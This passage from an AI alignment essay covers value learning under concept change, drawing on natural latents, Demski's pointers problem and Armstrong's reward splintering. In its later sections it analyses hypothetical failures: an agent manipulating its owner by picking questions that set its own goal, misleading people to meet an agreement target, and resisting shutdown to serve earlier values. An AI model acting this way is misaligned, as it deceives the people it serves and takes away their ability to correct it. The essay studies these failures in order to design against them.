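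Natural latents suit the plan because, under the theorem's conditions, a new model must contain them. The agent can also detect within its own model when a concept stops being a natural latent, and then stop acting on that concept. De Blanc's search, by contrast, always returns some map, even if it is a poor one.

Defining an agent's values only over natural latents leaves out values that depend on anything else. Suppose a widower asks an agent to look after his garden. A healthy garden may well be a natural latent, since any two large parts of it provide evidence of the same good soil, watering and care. But he also values one crooked apple tree because his wife planted it, and the only record of this is his memory. An agent that values only the garden's health would replace the tree with any healthier one, however small the improvement, because its goal gives no weight to the tree's history.

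An agent that protects only natural latents may be careless with things it could never restore. Information in a natural latent exists in several places, so if one copy disappears, the agent can recover it from another. But if information exists in only one place, losing it is often permanent.

One response is to add the missing values as separate terms, using the narrower latents that condensation allows. This would work for the apple tree if the widower thought to mention it. A more cautious response is to define the agent's main goal over natural latents and have the agent avoid irreversible changes to everything else. But nearly every action changes something irreversibly, so someone has to say which changes matter. It is hard to estimate how much of what people value lies outside natural latents, and no one seems to have measured it.

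### Letting the valuer decide

All these approaches leave a choice that the agent can't make from facts about the world, such as how much to value jadeite or whether the apple tree matters. The obvious person to make that choice is the one who holds the values. Demski argues for a version of this in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. In his example, a group of people want to eliminate depression, which they think of as a single hidden condition. Many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all these links but have no variable for depression itself.

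Demski proposes that the AI use whichever model people themselves would trust to track what they care about. They could reasonably trust that model more than their own judgement, just as they might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression and developed better treatments from it. He doubts that the AI should simply use the best available translation, because even the best one may be bad. The AI would do a poor job if it went back to people's simpler model, and it should not aim to convince them that depression is cured.

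This proposal relies on people believing that the AI's estimates follow the truth. If the target were instead agreement between the AI's estimates and people's, the AI could meet it by misleading people, which is the same flaw the human simulator has.

An agent can't work out people's values from their behaviour alone, so it still has to ask. Armstrong has shown that many combinations of values and errors explain the same choices, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't remove the ambiguity. Someone who always orders tea may like it, or may dislike it and keep choosing badly. People usually guess each other's wishes correctly because they start with shared assumptions about what is normal, and an AI would need those assumptions too.

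Sometimes people don't know how their own values should change when their concepts do. Demski imagines people who justify honesty, diligence and family loyalty as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep all these values, drop them all, or work out which ones they would have held anyway. The third response resembles rescuing the utility function. They might not trust their first reaction, and might want a wiser version of themselves to decide.

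One reader objects, much as Johnston did about souls, that most of people's motives for protecting their families don't depend on a belief in ghosts. The agent would still need to know which values do depend on such a belief.

### Who decides how to decide?

Asking for advice on how to extend a concept to new situations leads to a regress. A person who relies on advice about how to extend "depression" needs some idea of what counts as good advice. But people also formed the concept of "good advice" in familiar conditions, and it may split into several meanings when the adviser is an AI that can predict their reactions.

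*Reward splintering for AI design* shows how this could happen. Suppose the jade-making agent can ask its owner one of two questions. It expects the answer to support the valuation (100, 0) if it asks which stone is rarer and more brilliant, and (1, 11) if it asks which stone the ancient carvers used. Because it can predict both answers, choosing the question amounts to choosing its own goal. An agent that counts its future score under whatever valuation the owner adopts would ask the first question, since it could then score 100 per unit instead of 11.

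Armstrong suggests giving the agent examples of manipulative and honest questions, and having it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. The agent could also ask people whether a new question is manipulative, but a sufficiently capable agent could influence that answer too. He accepts that at some point people would have nothing left to teach the agent, because it could have got the opposite answer by asking differently. The agent would then have to finish the extrapolation using its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

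Demski considers several ways to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate the person it serves. The agent could serve the person's values as they are at each moment, so that it would gain nothing by changing what the person wants later. But its goal would then change whenever the person's values did, and its plans would be only as consistent as the person's. Or it could serve the values the person had just before switching it on. This is more stable, but if the person later changed their mind and tried to shut the agent down, it might resist because it would still be serving their earlier values.

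A third idea, which Demski thinks comes from Armstrong, is for the agent to plan as if it couldn't influence the person's values. This requires a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, and it can make the agent's predictions wrong. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and would react the same way to a remark. An agent that ignores its influence on Sally will expect only Ben to react, and may make a plan that depends on a disagreement between them that never happens.

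The regress usually ends quickly in everyday cases. A jade collector and their friends would mostly agree about which questions were fair, and the collector could change their mind next year if the answer turned out badly. The regress is much harder to end when the agent can predict and shape every answer, or when its first action is irreversible. Designers therefore have good reason to settle what counts as a fair question, and whose answer is final, while the agent is still too weak to influence the decision.
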